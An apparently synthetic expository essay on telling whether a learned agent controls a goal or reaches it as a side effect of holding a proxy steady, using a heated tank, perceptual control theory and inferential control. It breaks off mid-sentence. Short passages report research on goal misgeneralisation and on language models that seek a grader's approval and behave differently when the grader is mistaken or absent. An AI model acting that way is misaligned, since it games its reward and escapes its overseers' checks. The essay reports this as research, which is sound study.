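# Distinguishing goal control from goal achievement as a side effect in learned agents

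## The question and the terms it needs

A learned agent is a program that acts on its surroundings in ways it acquired through training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Such an agent can reliably bring about a result that none of its inputs measures. It may be steering toward that result, or it may be holding some other quantity steady and producing the result as a side effect. In familiar surroundings, an observer sees the same behaviour either way. Work on telling the two cases apart comes from control engineering, a school of psychology that treats behaviour as control, causal definitions of intention, and research on the goals and internal workings of trained agents.

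In a simple example, a controller sets the power of a heating element in the middle of a tank of liquid, and heat leaks through the tank's wall into the room. The owners want the core of the tank at 60 degrees, and they have trained the controller until it achieves that day after day. But the controller can read only a thermometer on the wall, which is cooler than the core. The room's temperature hardly changed during training.

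At least three different controllers could have performed equally well in that training. A fixed-heating controller does not use the thermometer. It supplies the element with constant power, at the level that balances the heat lost in that room when the core is at 60. A wall-holding controller keeps the wall at the temperature it has in that room when the core is at 60, raising the power when the wall is cooler and lowering it when the wall is warmer. An estimating controller calculates the core temperature from the wall reading and the power it has been supplying, then corrects the heating by the difference between that estimate and 60. A second thermometer placed in the core would read 60 degrees in all three cases.

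### Training, and a reward the agent never observes

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a program by scoring its attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent keeps an internal state, which may be just the latest observation or a running summary of all observations so far. A policy turns that internal state into an action. The environment then returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state. In the tank, the action is a power setting, the observation is a wall reading, and the policy is the rule for choosing settings from readings. The three controllers are three different policies. Murphy also uses a separate symbol for the state of the world, because an observation may leave part of that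 state hidden, as the wall reading does with the core temperature.

A reward is a number that scores how things are going at each step. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. For the tank, the trainers could set the reward higher the closer the core comes to 60. To do so they need the core temperature, which they can get by leaving a second thermometer in the core during training or by training on a simulated tank in which every temperature is available. The controller does not need the core temperature or the reward as an input, because the reward goes to the procedure that adjusts the policy. *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the formal counterpart, defining a decision problem as partially observable when the reward depends on a state that the agent cannot observe directly,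 and not on the current observation alone.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a way to train walking robots in simulation with two networks. The critic evaluates actions during training, using quantities that nobody can measure directly on a real machine. The actor chooses the actions using only observations available in the real world, and later runs the robot by itself. *Around the World* (2026) applies this to a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams. The reward includes a term for tracking linear velocity. The critic receives the true velocity of the robot's body, along with its height and the pushes that the simulator applies to it. The actor receives none of these, since on the real robot they are either missing or much noisier. The true speed therefore shapes the walking policy during training, even though the policy never reads it. As in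 the tank problem, the question is whether the finished policy reconstructs its speed from its other inputs or has settled into a gait that happens to produce the right speed.

It helps to distinguish the reward from the agent's observation of it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The agent now observes no reward, but its task is the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards. In Murphy's diagram, by contrast, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal. This fits some systems well but the tank poorly, because there would be no puzzle if the controller could compare the true core temperature with 60.

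A reward for some result also does not show that the trained agent pursues that result. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates this by replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". If a person presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a trash can, each press strengthens whatever internal rules led to the trash going in, such as a rule to grab when a trash detector fires near the centre of the camera image. Likewise, in the tank, a high score for a 60-degree core strengthens whatever produced that temperature, whether that was a constant power, a steady wall or a calculation. The quantity that the training process rewards is called the training objective, and it can be known without knowing what the trained agent's actions depend on.

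### Feedback, control and things that move together

In a feedback loop, a system's action changes something the system senses, and what it senses affects its next action. When the wall cools, the wall-holding controller adds power, which warms the wall, and the controller then reduces the power. The fixed-heating controller also changes the wall temperature, but it has no feedback loop because the temperature doesn't affect its heating.

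A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps at or near a preferred value, called the reference value, by acting against whatever would change it. For the wall-holding controller, the controlled variable is the temperature of the wall. A disturbance is any influence on a variable other than the system's own action, such as a draught from an open window or a delivery of cold liquid into the tank. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) explains the same terms with blood sugar. The body sets a reference value for glucose and releases more from its stores when the level falls below it. On this view, a sugary meal is a disturbance to the glucose level, whereas an older psychology would have called it a stimulus that triggers a response. The paper's other example is the brightness of the light reaching the eye, which a person can keep comfortable through actions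 as different as narrowing the pupil, turning away, stepping into the shade and putting on sunglasses.

A controller can counteract a disturbance without detecting it. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* defines control as acting to achieve intended results despite disturbances that are unpredictable and often undetectable. The wall-holding controller works without a window sensor because its reading of the wall already includes any effect the draught has there.

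Marken uses a parable from the psychologist William James to show why reaching an end is poor evidence of aiming at it. Iron filings move toward a magnet and Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. The fixed-heating controller is like the filings because it gets the core to 60 as long as nothing interferes. The wall-holding controller overcomes obstacles as Romeo does, but when it compensates for a draught, it is keeping the wall temperature steady, not the core temperature. James's test blocks the route to a goal that has already been identified, and it was not designed to detect an agent that is pursuing something closely related to its apparent goal.

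The target variable is the quantity in the world whose achievement is in question, here the core temperature. A proxy is another quantity that moves with the target variable in familiar conditions but can diverge from it in others, as the wall temperature can. In Marken's aircraft example, the target variable is the aircraft's actual attitude, and the proxy is the displayed pitch, roll and yaw. The pilot keeps the displayed values where she wants them, and the actual attitude moves with them. William Powers, the control engineer whose theory Marken is presenting, used the term "objectivized side effects" for what happens in the world while a person controls her own perceptions. Powers granted that someone who only wants pilots not to hit the ground loses nothing by placing the pilot's goal out in the world. This does not hold for someone who wants to know how the pilot works. His term is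 broad enough to include results that an agent tracks perfectly well, which would make nearly everything a side effect. For trained agents, it is more useful to call a result a side effect when it occurs only because it happens to move with the quantity the agent does control.

A separating situation is one in which controlling the target variable requires a different action from controlling a given proxy. A cold delivery into the tank does little to separate core from wall, since both cool and both need more heat. A cold room does separate them, because more heat escapes through the wall. To keep the wall at its old temperature, the wall-holding controller has to drive more heat out from the middle, which requires a hotter core, so the core rises above 60 while the controller's own reading stays on target. The fixed-heating controller changes nothing, and its core cools with the room. Only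 the estimating controller keeps the core at 60, by letting the wall run a little colder.

A similar idea appears in research on trained agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to go to the cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner. They call a maze layout "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is best by the proxy goal is also best by the true one, and "distinguishing" when some policy that is perfect by the proxy goal falls short by the true one. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because they want to know whether training in a given layout ever penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner, which never happens in a non-distinguishing layout. In their basic setting, the policy observes the whole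 layout, including the cheese, so an agent can learn a proxy goal even when it can see the target. The tank controller, which cannot see its target, is if anything in a worse position.

A situation can separate the target from one proxy and leave it tied to another. The cold room separates the core temperature from the wall temperature but not from the estimating controller's calculation, which remains correct. A crust of scale on the inside of the wall would separate it from both. Heat would pass through less easily, so the core would be hotter at the same wall reading and power. All three controllers would carry on exactly as before while the core rose above 60, and the estimating controller would still calculate 60 from figures that no longer held. It is harder to say whether this controller has stopped steering toward the core temperature or is still doing so with bad information than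 to say anything about the other two.

### The question

Given an agent that reliably achieves X and does not sense X, is its action organised around X or around something else?

"Reliably" means across the conditions in which people have observed the agent, which may be narrow. "Does not sense X" means that no input measures X, though the agent might be able to infer X from the inputs it has. "Organised around X" means, roughly, that the agent's actions depend, directly or indirectly, on the state of X and tend to restore X when something disturbs it. This does not depend on what the agent's builders intended. The owners of the tank wanted a warm core from all three controllers, so their intention cannot show which controller they have. The question also does not depend on whether a heating controller has experiences or desires.

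The answer matters because it predicts what the agent will do once the proxy no longer tracks X. In the training room, the owners have no reason to care which controller they have. Before the first cold winter they do, because the remedies differ. With the wall-holding controller, they should lower the wall's reference value as the room cools. With the estimating controller, they can leave the settings alone and check the wall for scale now and then. With the fixed-heating controller, somebody has to watch the weather and adjust the heating.

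The same prediction matters for systems more complex than a heater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to detect which hospital had taken the X-ray. The paper itself studies language models, where the proxy is the judgement of whatever grades the model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it believes the grader rewards can look identical while the grader is watching and judging correctly, but they behave differently when the grader is mistaken or absent.

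## What it is for a variable to be controlled

The wall-holding controller keeps the tank wall at a constant temperature without a window sensor or any warning of cold deliveries. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) shows how this is possible with two short equations.

### A loop in two equations

Let P be the controlled variable, R its reference value, O the controller's output, and D the combined effect of all disturbances. Kennaway's simplest controller and its surroundings then obey

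rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The equation for O describes the controller. R − P is the error, the difference between the variable and its reference value, and the gain k sets how fast the output changes for an error of a given size. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its output adds up the errors so far. The equation for P describes the world, where the variable is the sum of the controller's output O and the effect of everything else, D, which does not appear in the controller's equation.

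Suppose that R is 0, k is 100 per second, and everything starts at 0. Then D jumps to 1 and stays there. P jumps to 1 as well, because O has not moved yet. The error is −1, so O starts to fall at 100 units per second. A thousandth of a second later, O is about −0.1 and P is about 0.9. The error is now smaller, so O falls a little more slowly, and the next thousandth of a second brings P to 0.81. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about a third of the original error is left after ten steps and about half a per cent after fifty. O comes to rest at −1, exactly opposite to D, although nothing in the controller measures D. It stays there because its rate of change is zero when there is no error.

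With any other reference value, O settles at R − D and P settles at R. The controlled variable therefore follows a lasting change in R but moves only briefly after a lasting change in D.

A real tank responds more slowly because heat takes time to travel from the element to the wall. Kennaway models such delays by letting the output act on P only after a lag, and finds that the loop is stable only if the gain is below about one divided by the lag. If heat took ten minutes to reach the wall, a controller that corrected much more than a tenth of the error per minute would overshoot by more each time. Delay therefore limits how fast every controller can correct errors, and disturbances that change faster than that will still affect the controlled variable.

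### Why correlations mislead

Kennaway simulated this loop for 1,000 seconds with a gain of 100 and R fixed at 0. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly with a standard deviation of 1. It changed over times of about a second, which is slow compared with the controller's response time of a hundredth of a second. He measured performance by the disturbance rejection ratio, which is the standard deviation of the disturbance divided by that of the error. The ratio was 23.2, so P varied about a twenty-third as much as it would have without the controller.

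He then calculated how strongly each pair of variables was correlated, on the usual scale from −1 to 1.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, each affects the other | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, since unrelated signals of this kind often correlate by a few hundredths by chance. Variables with a direct causal link therefore have correlations close to zero, while those without one are almost perfectly correlated.

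All three numbers follow from the equations. With R at 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O. A quantity that wanders within limits has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each level as often going up as going down. The output and the controlled variable are therefore uncorrelated even though each drives the other. Since P hardly varies, O must almost mirror D, which gives the −0.999. The remaining 0.043 is one divided by 23.2. A disturbance leaves less trace in the controlled variable when the controller works better.

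Kennaway criticizes statistical methods that infer causes from passive observations by assuming Faithfulness, which he sums up as "no causation without correlation". Defenders of this assumption accept that two influences could cancel exactly, but regard this as an unlikely coincidence. A control system, however, works by producing such a cancellation. Neither collecting more data nor measuring most of the disturbances restores the missing correlations. If an observer could measure every disturbance, their sum plus the output would correlate perfectly with P. In another run, Kennaway supposed that the observer could measure disturbances making up only 90% of the variance. The correlation was then 0.132, because the unmeasured tenth was still several times larger than the variation left in P.

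His example of a candle beside a thermostat shows how this could mislead someone. The candle warms the thermostat, so the furnace cuts back and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who did not know about the thermostat would see the furnace's output fall whenever someone lit the candle, and might look for a candle detector in the furnace.

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), by the founder of perceptual control theory, reports the same pattern in people. Volunteers used a hand-held stick to keep a cursor level on a screen while a computer added an invisible random disturbance to the cursor's position. The stick's position usually correlated with the disturbance at above 0.99 in absolute value, and with the cursor at below 0.1, although the volunteers could see only the cursor. Powers then changed the program so that the cursor's movement was no longer proportional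 to the stick's. The curve relating disturbance to stick position changed to match, and most volunteers noticed nothing. A psychologist who treated the disturbance as a stimulus and the stick movement as a response would have found a precise law and attributed it to the person, even though the apparatus entirely determined its shape. Powers called this mistake a behavioural illusion.

The same caution applies to any agent whose goal is in doubt. If its actions closely follow some quantity, the agent may be controlling that quantity, or the quantity may keep disturbing a different variable that the agent controls.

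### A controller and a ball in a bowl

Many things stay where they are without control. A ball pushed from the bottom of a bowl moves a little way up the side, and gravity pulls it back harder the further it goes. In Kennaway's comparison, D is the push, P the ball's position, and O the pull of gravity along the slope. Once the ball has settled, O and P are both proportional to D, so the ball stays displaced for as long as the push lasts. With the integrating controller, P returns to its reference value even while the push continues. Kennaway adds that a controller draws on a source of energy, whereas a bowl or a nail does not.

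The fixed-heating tank behaves like a ball in a bowl, even though it is plugged in. After a single cold delivery, its core cools and then drifts back towards 60 degrees at constant power, because a cooler tank loses less heat to the room. In a lasting draught, the core settles at a lower temperature. Recovery from a brief disturbance is therefore weak evidence of control, and a lasting disturbance is more informative. Using energy is not enough for control either, because the supply has to change with the error.

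The pattern of correlations does not always distinguish a controller from a bowl. An article in The Psychologist lists, among the predictions of perceptual control theory, that a controlled input will have no reliable statistical relationship with the output. This is true of the integrating controller. But Kennaway also describes a controller whose output is proportional to the present error. If its reference value stays constant, its output must correlate perfectly with the controlled variable, just as in the bowl. This controller also leaves a small lasting error, as a steep bowl would. Telling the two apart requires finding out what produces the opposition.

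### The disturbance test

Powers devised a procedure for this, which his followers call the Test for the Controlled Variable. In perceptual control theory, organisms vary their actions in order to keep their perceptions at reference values set inside them. The actions themselves are only means, so a psychologist who wants to understand an action has to find the perception it protects. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, gives the test in nine steps, which reduce to these:

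1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Predict what a disturbance would do to that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply disturbances of different sizes and in different directions.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and try another variable.
5. If it moves much less, find out what is cancelling the disturbance, and check that this changes systematically as the disturbance changes.
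6. Find the means by which the system senses the variable, and block it. If control continues, this was the wrong sensor. If no sensor turns up, the test has not shown that a control system exists.

Powers illustrates the steps with a life-sized statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. If an iron rod props it up from behind, the prediction that it would tilt was wrong because it left out the rod, and nothing more needs explaining. But suppose the base tilts west whenever someone pushes the statue east, always by the right amount to counter the push. Wires run from motors in the base to a black box. Covering a nearby photocell switches on the floodlights, but the statue still resists, so the photocell is not the sensor. The sensors are strain gauges in the base that register where the statue's weight bears down. When the experimenter disconnects them, the statue tilts.

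The system was keeping the weight centred on the base, not controlling the statue's angle as the experimenter had guessed. Centring the weight ordinarily keeps the statue upright too. Hanging a heavy bag on one of the statue's arms would distinguish the two, because the motors would then have to tilt the statue to bring the weight back to the centre. So even when a variable stays steady under every push, the system may instead be controlling something closely connected with it. This is partly why Powers includes the search for the sensor.

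The choice of disturbance also determines which hypotheses the test can rule out. After a cold delivery to the tank, the wall-holding controller restores both the core and wall temperatures, so either could be the controlled variable. In a cold room, only the wall temperature holds steady, which rules out the core. Disabling the wall thermometer would confirm that the system controls the wall temperature.

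Kennaway points out that the disturbance has to be gentle enough for the system to cope with. An experimenter who holds a variable in place by force will either overwhelm the controller and see it in an abnormal state, or fail to hold the variable and only add another disturbance. When Kennaway lowered the gain to 1 and made the disturbances change ten times faster than the controller could respond, the usual pattern of correlations disappeared. A failed test may therefore mean that the disturbance was too strong or too fast.

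*Detection of Intention*, a program by Marken (2012), lets anyone try the test. Three cars seem to follow a red car around a screen, but only one is controlling its position behind the red car. The other two happen to move along the same path. The user can't tell which is which by watching. When the user steers the red car off its course with a mouse, the controlling car changes course with it and the other two carry on as before.

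### Measuring control

The fourth step of the test compares two amounts of movement. Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, expresses this comparison as a ratio called stability, which is a variable's expected variation divided by its observed variation. The expected variation is how much the variable would have varied if the person had done nothing. A stability of 1 means no control, and a value far above 1 means good control.

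In Kennaway's simulation, P would have varied exactly as much as D if the output had stayed constant, so its expected standard deviation is 1. Its observed standard deviation was 1/23.2, or about 0.043. Stability is therefore 23.2, the same as the disturbance rejection ratio. But Marken does not specify whether "variation" means the standard deviation or its square, the variance. If it means the variance, the stability of the same run is about 538. Anyone comparing stability figures from two experiments needs to know which measure each one used.

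The measure is useful because it does not require the reference value. Marken suggests trying to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of its target. The average distance from the target is then about 100 pixels, which looks like poor control, but stability is high because the cursor stays there.

Powers used a related statistic in an experiment with four cursors. Zero meant no control, and negative values meant control. Each cursor had its own random disturbance, and a single stick moved all of them. He asked volunteers to pick one cursor and hold it steady. The chosen cursor usually scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs, so a short run can suggest weak control where there is none. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the volunteer lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

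Any such number depends on the prediction used to calculate it. Someone who did not know that an iron rod was propping up the statue would calculate a very high stability for it.

Marken, in *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, applies the same idea to what he calls mind reading. Three figures move about a screen while doughnuts stream towards them. The player silently chooses one figure and uses the mouse to make it dodge or bite the doughnuts. The mouse moves all three figures at once, and the program adds a different disturbance to each, so a spectator cannot tell which one the player chose. The program continuously calculates the correlation between each figure's movement and its own disturbance. The intended figure has the lowest correlation, because the player is cancelling its disturbance. Once identified, the figure changes into someone else, and the player can switch to another.

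The simplest case, in which the player holds one figure still, shows why this works. The player has to move the mouse equally and oppositely to that figure's disturbance, so the figure's position hardly correlates with the disturbance. Every other figure moves by the sum of those mouse movements and its own disturbance, which the player isn't cancelling. If the disturbances are independent and equally strong, the position of each of these other figures will have a correlation of about 0.7 with its own disturbance.

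The program knows the disturbances exactly, because it generates them, and it has only three candidate variables to choose from. An investigator usually has neither advantage, and even a simple screen can offer many more candidates. When Powers asked volunteers to hold constant some aspect of the four-cursor display other than a single cursor's position, most were baffled at first. Then they found that they could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, keep three in a straight line, or hold a fixed angle between three. He counted 16 possible controlled variables, including the four single positions. While a volunteer was keeping two cursors level, a program that checked only single cursors would have found none of them steady, so a negative result applies only to the variables tested.

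### Why observers miss it

People who watch someone control a variable seldom recognise that this is what the person is doing. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, tested this with a demonstration that Powers had devised. Two people stand at a whiteboard, holding pens through the opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together in the middle. One of them, the demonstrator, moves his pen freely. The other, a volunteer, is told to keep the knot over a dot on the board. The volunteer has to move in the opposite direction to the demonstrator, and the resulting line looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

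In Study 1, visitors to university open days watched a 32-second video of this and wrote down what they thought the volunteer's instructions were. None answered correctly. Many wrote that the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. Willett and colleagues report 102 participants in one place and 104 in another. They classify 96 people, or 94%, as showing what they call control blindness, which fits the total of 102. After participants learned the answer and watched the video again, 75% rated the answer as likely to be correct. The count given with that percentage, 87, fits neither total.

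Study 2 took place online, and its instructions mentioned that the rubber band had a knot in the middle. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 answered correctly. In Study 3, the researchers told some participants to watch the knot closely and others to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of 40 in the knot group and 4 of 39 in the pen group were correct. The researchers conclude that inattention does not explain the effect, but many people in the knot group may have been watching the pen anyway, which weakens the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, that group rated the time they had spent looking at the knot at 4.78 on average, and the time looking at the pen at 4.30.

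The researchers also built a computer model of the volunteer. In the simulation, the demonstrator's recorded pen movements pulled on the knot, and the simulated volunteer's only input was the knot's position. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real volunteer's and traced nearly the same kangaroos. This shows that the drawing and the mirroring can both arise as side effects of keeping the knot in place, but it does not rule out that the volunteer was deliberately mirroring the demonstrator, which would produce much the same line. Pushing the knot with a finger would distinguish the two explanations, because only a person controlling the knot would move the pen to compensate. In this case, the viewers' answers can be judged wrong because the researchers knew what the volunteer had been instructed to do.

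The model fitted best when its reference value for the knot was 32 pixels to one side of the dot and 10 pixels above or below it. With the reference set exactly on the dot, the model's typical error more than doubled, from 3% to 7% of the range. The researchers attribute this to the volunteer seeing the board at an angle and lining up the knot and dot as they appeared from that angle. If that is right, the volunteer controlled the apparent alignment and got the true alignment only approximately. The instruction was about the true alignment, but neither the volunteer nor anyone watching would have had reason to notice the difference.

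### Objections to the theory

Critics have argued that control theory offers only an analogy between people and machines. Powers quotes the engineering psychologist Chapanis, who wrote in 1961 that whenever anyone used the word "model" he replaced it with "analogy". Powers replied that the machines were originally modeled on people. Engineers of the 1930s built control systems to do jobs that only people and animals had been able to do, such as keeping a meter at a chosen reading, and had to study how a human controller did it. This is a fair point about the history, but it does not prove that people work like the machines that replaced them. Better evidence is that simple models closely reproduce what individual people do.

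Another critic suggested that Powers's volunteers had memorised the disturbance, which in his early experiments followed a regular wave. Powers switched to a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours, and practised volunteers cancelled it almost completely.

Psychologists also tried to defend the stimulus-response picture by describing a loop as a chain, in which a stimulus causes a response, the response changes the stimulus, and the new stimulus causes another response. Powers showed that this description fails if each response follows at full strength. His volunteers opposed a deviation of the cursor with a force at least 30 times its size. If they had done this in separate jumps, each deviation would have produced another 30 times larger in the opposite direction, and the cursor would have flown off the screen. The description gives the same result as a continuous loop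 if the output moves only part of the way at each step, ideally about one thirty-first of the way in this example. It therefore fails as a defence of the stimulus-response picture, but a system can control a variable in steps.

Manual control theory, a rival branch of research, uses the same equations but places the reference value outside the person, for instance in the target on a pilot's display. Marken objects that this treats the person as a device for converting errors into movements and hides the fact that people choose their own reference values. An experiment by Powers supports Marken's objection. Volunteers who were asked to hold the cursor in "some other position" picked one and kept the cursor there just as accurately, though nothing on the screen marked it.

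A more serious challenge is that a system could protect a variable without feedback from it, by measuring the disturbances and calculating the output needed to cancel them. A heating system could do this using the outdoor temperature and the thickness of the walls. Kennaway replies that the system would then fail to oppose any disturbance it didn't measure, and any mistake in its model of the surroundings would affect the variable. He accepts that real controllers sometimes perform better with such calculations. He shows that calculation alone is fragile, but not how much of it animals and people use.

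The broadest doubt about the theory is how much behaviour it explains. Moving a cursor is a narrow task, and success there does not show that all behaviour is control. Powers warned against assuming a control system in every example of behaviour, although he also expected his methods to start a scientific revolution in psychology and biology. The disturbance test is useful even if the theory does not explain all behaviour, because it tests only whether one system controls one variable, and the result can be negative.

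### Does control require sensing?

The last step of the test, which requires that the system sense the variable, remains a difficulty. Powers held that control systems control what they sense, so a variable with no sensor has not passed the test. Kennaway likewise maintains that a system cannot control a variable without sensing the variable itself, and cannot control it more accurately than it senses it.

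The estimating controller keeps the core at 60 degrees despite the disturbance from a cold room, and an investigator can see that extra heating is opposing that disturbance. But the only sensor is on the wall, whose temperature has fallen. According to the last step, nobody has shown that a control system for the core exists.

Powers allowed a system to sense a controlled variable indirectly, by computing it from simpler perceptions, as with the distance between two cursors. Marken's example is the taste of lemonade, which a person constructs from the effects of sugar, acid and oils on the tongue. No single thing in the glass corresponds to that taste. On this view, the estimating controller might count as sensing the core through its calculation.

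However, the positions of the two cursors determine the distance between them, whereas the wall reading and the heating power do not fully determine the core temperature. It also depends on how well the wall conducts heat, which scale can change without affecting the calculation. Either the core temperature was never a controlled variable, even while it held steady in a cold room, or a system can control something that it does not sense.

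## Controlling a variable that is not sensed

Chemical engineers often have to control quantities that they cannot measure in time. For example, a distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, and its operators need to control the purity of the products. Joseph (1999), in *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications*, notes that the instruments for measuring purity are expensive, hard to maintain and slow, so operators rely on thermometers inside the column. They can use the readings in two ways. In indirect control, the controller holds a sensed proxy steady, such as the temperature at one level of the column, so that the unsensed target variable stays near its desired value. In inferential control, the controller estimates the target variable from the measurements and acts on the estimate. Joseph calls both methods inferential control, but Hori, Skogestad and Alstad,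 in *Perfect Steady-State Indirect Control*, give them separate names. The wall-holding controller uses indirect control, and the estimating controller uses inferential control.

### Holding a proxy steady

According to Joseph, indirect control works when the controller's action and the disturbance affect the proxy and the target variable in the same proportions. In that case, any action that restores the proxy also restores the target.

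Joseph's model of an industrial column comes close to meeting this condition. A lasting disturbance of one unit would eventually shift the product by 1.44 units if nothing opposed it. His figures imply that holding the proxy constant would reduce this shift to about 0.035 units, or 2.4% of its original size. The controller's actions also begin to affect the proxy after only 2 units of time, compared with 27 for the product. In his simulations, holding the proxy steady worked better than feedback from the product itself. An agent that controls a proxy therefore does not always perform worse than one that controls the target.

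The condition can hold for one disturbance and fail for another. Hori and colleagues describe columns whose controller holds two flow ratios constant. This keeps the products almost unchanged when the amount of mixture entering the column varies, but not when the mixture's composition does. Someone who had seen only the amount vary could easily conclude that the column controls the purity of its products.

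Skogestad (2000), in *Self-optimizing control*, made the choice of proxy a matter of calculation. Let J be the cost of running a system, which depends on the controller's actions and on the disturbances. Let J_opt be the lowest cost that anyone could achieve under the same disturbances. The loss is then

L = J − J_opt

Skogestad calls a control scheme self-optimizing if it keeps the loss acceptable with fixed reference values, without recomputing them when disturbances occur. If the aim is to keep a target variable at a desired value, the loss is the variable's distance from that value.

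His best-known example, from *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (2004), is a marathon runner. The runner tries to minimize total running time by choosing how much energy to put in, and the slope of the road is the disturbance. Staying a metre behind the leader fails if the leader is too fast, and doesn't help someone running alone. Keeping a constant speed demands too much on a steep climb. Keeping a constant heart rate is better because it makes the runner slow down uphill, without needing to sense the slope or the finishing time.

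In his lecture slides, *Self-optimizing control Theory*, Skogestad refines this rule by adding a second signal. He supposes that each degree of slope raises the best heart rate by 0.25 beats per minute and lowers the best speed by 0.2 metres per second. The sum of the heart rate and 1.25 times the speed has the same best value on every slope. On a 4-degree climb, the best heart rate is 1 higher and 1.25 times the best speed is 1 lower, so the sum is unchanged. A runner who holds the sum at that value will adjust correctly to a slope she never measures.

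The choice of proxy can matter a great deal even when several look equally good at the start. In a 2003 paper, also titled *Self-optimizing control*, Skogestad considers a plant that blends streams of different octane and price into 98-octane petrol as cheaply as possible. Under the original conditions, fixing the flow of any one of three streams gives the cheapest blend. Then the octane of one stream rises from 95 to 97. Fixing that stream's flow now costs nearly 5% more than the new best blend, while fixing the second stream's flow costs about 0.3% more. Fixing the third's is impossible, because the blend would need a negative amount of another stream.

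A proxy that matches the target less closely can be better to control if it responds more strongly to the controller's action. In one example from Skogestad's slides, the cost is (u − d)², where u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance. The best value of 0.1(u − d) is zero whatever d is, but this quantity responds so weakly to u that a sensor error of one unit puts u wrong by 10, for a loss of 100. The best value of 10u − 5d changes with d, but this quantity responds much more strongly to u, and its worst loss is only 0.26 for a disturbance and sensor error of combined size one. For the same reason, training that rewards good results could favour an imperfect proxy that responds strongly to the agent's actions.

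Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, in *Self-Optimizing Control*, stress that "self-optimizing" describes how engineers choose the controlled variables, not a property of the controller. The engineers use a model of the plant beforehand to find a good proxy, and the finished controller only holds that proxy steady. For a learned agent, training could take the place of the engineers. The agent's proxy would then suit the target variable even though nothing in the agent referred to that target.

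Skogestad suggests something similar about living cells. A cell cannot calculate its best overall behaviour, so he supposes that natural selection has given it simple loops that hold well-chosen quantities constant. Biologists who identified those quantities could try to infer what selection had been reducing. If this is right, the variables that an agent controls are evidence about its training objective, even when the agent does not control the quantity in that objective.

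### Estimating the target

Inferential control is possible only if the measurements carry enough information about the target. FBSwiki's *Output Feedback*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, calls a system observable if its inputs and outputs over some interval of time are enough to determine its state. Suppose an instrument reports a car's position every second. The car's speed is then observable, because it can be calculated from two successive positions. If the instrument reported only speed, the car's position would not be observable, because two cars driving a kilometre apart at the same speed would always produce identical readings.

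Peet points out in *Observability* that a controller needs to know the state at every moment, so calculating it from a stretch of past readings gives the answer too late. A state estimator, also called an observer, is a program that continuously estimates the state by running a model of the system alongside the real one and giving the model the same inputs.

The simplest version never checks its model against the measurements. Chen, in *Observers and Observer State FB*, explains why this fails in practice. An error in the starting guess grows or shrinks according to the system's own behaviour, and a disturbance that the model leaves out makes the estimate wrong. The usual remedy, named after the engineer David Luenberger, is to correct every prediction:

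new estimate = predicted state + K × (actual measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain K sets how strongly a surprising measurement changes the estimate. When the state has several parts, each part has its own gain.

For the car, the estimator stores a position and a speed, and adds them to predict the position one second later. The gain is 1 for position and 0.5 for speed. The car starts at 0 and travels at 4 metres per second, while both of the estimator's values start at 0. After one second, the measured position is 4 and the predicted position was 0, so the speed estimate rises by half the difference, to 2. The next prediction is 4 + 2 = 6, but the measurement is 8, so the speed estimate rises to 3. A second later it is 3.5. The error in the speed estimate halves every second, although the estimator never receives a measurement of speed. A walking robot whose policy has no speed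 input could in principle recover its speed in a similar way.

A higher gain corrects errors in the estimate faster, including those caused by a wrong model, but also lets in more of the sensor's noise. The Kalman filter, a widely used estimator, calculates the gain from the expected size of the disturbances and of the measurement noise.

The correction is itself a feedback loop that keeps the gap between predicted and actual measurements small. It cannot remove an error that does not affect any measurement, but such an error may be harmless if it decays on its own. Peet's lecture gives the corresponding condition, detectability, which requires only that the unstable parts of the state be observable.

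A controller can act on an estimate as if it were a measurement. Lee (1991), in a thesis on inferential control, says an engineer can either design the target estimator and the feedback controller independently or design one system that estimates the whole state and regulates it. Joseph prefers to estimate the effect a disturbance will have on the target, so that the controller can act before the target moves. A controller that corrects only the estimated present value has to wait for an error.

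### The tank in numbers

A simplified tank makes it possible to calculate what each kind of controller does. In this version, the heater warms the wall from outside and a stream of cold liquid runs through the core, so the core is cooler than the wall. Let u be the temperature that the heater alone would give the wall, and let d be the number of degrees that the surroundings add to it. The stream keeps the core f degrees below the wall. Once everything has settled, the wall temperature W and the core temperature T are

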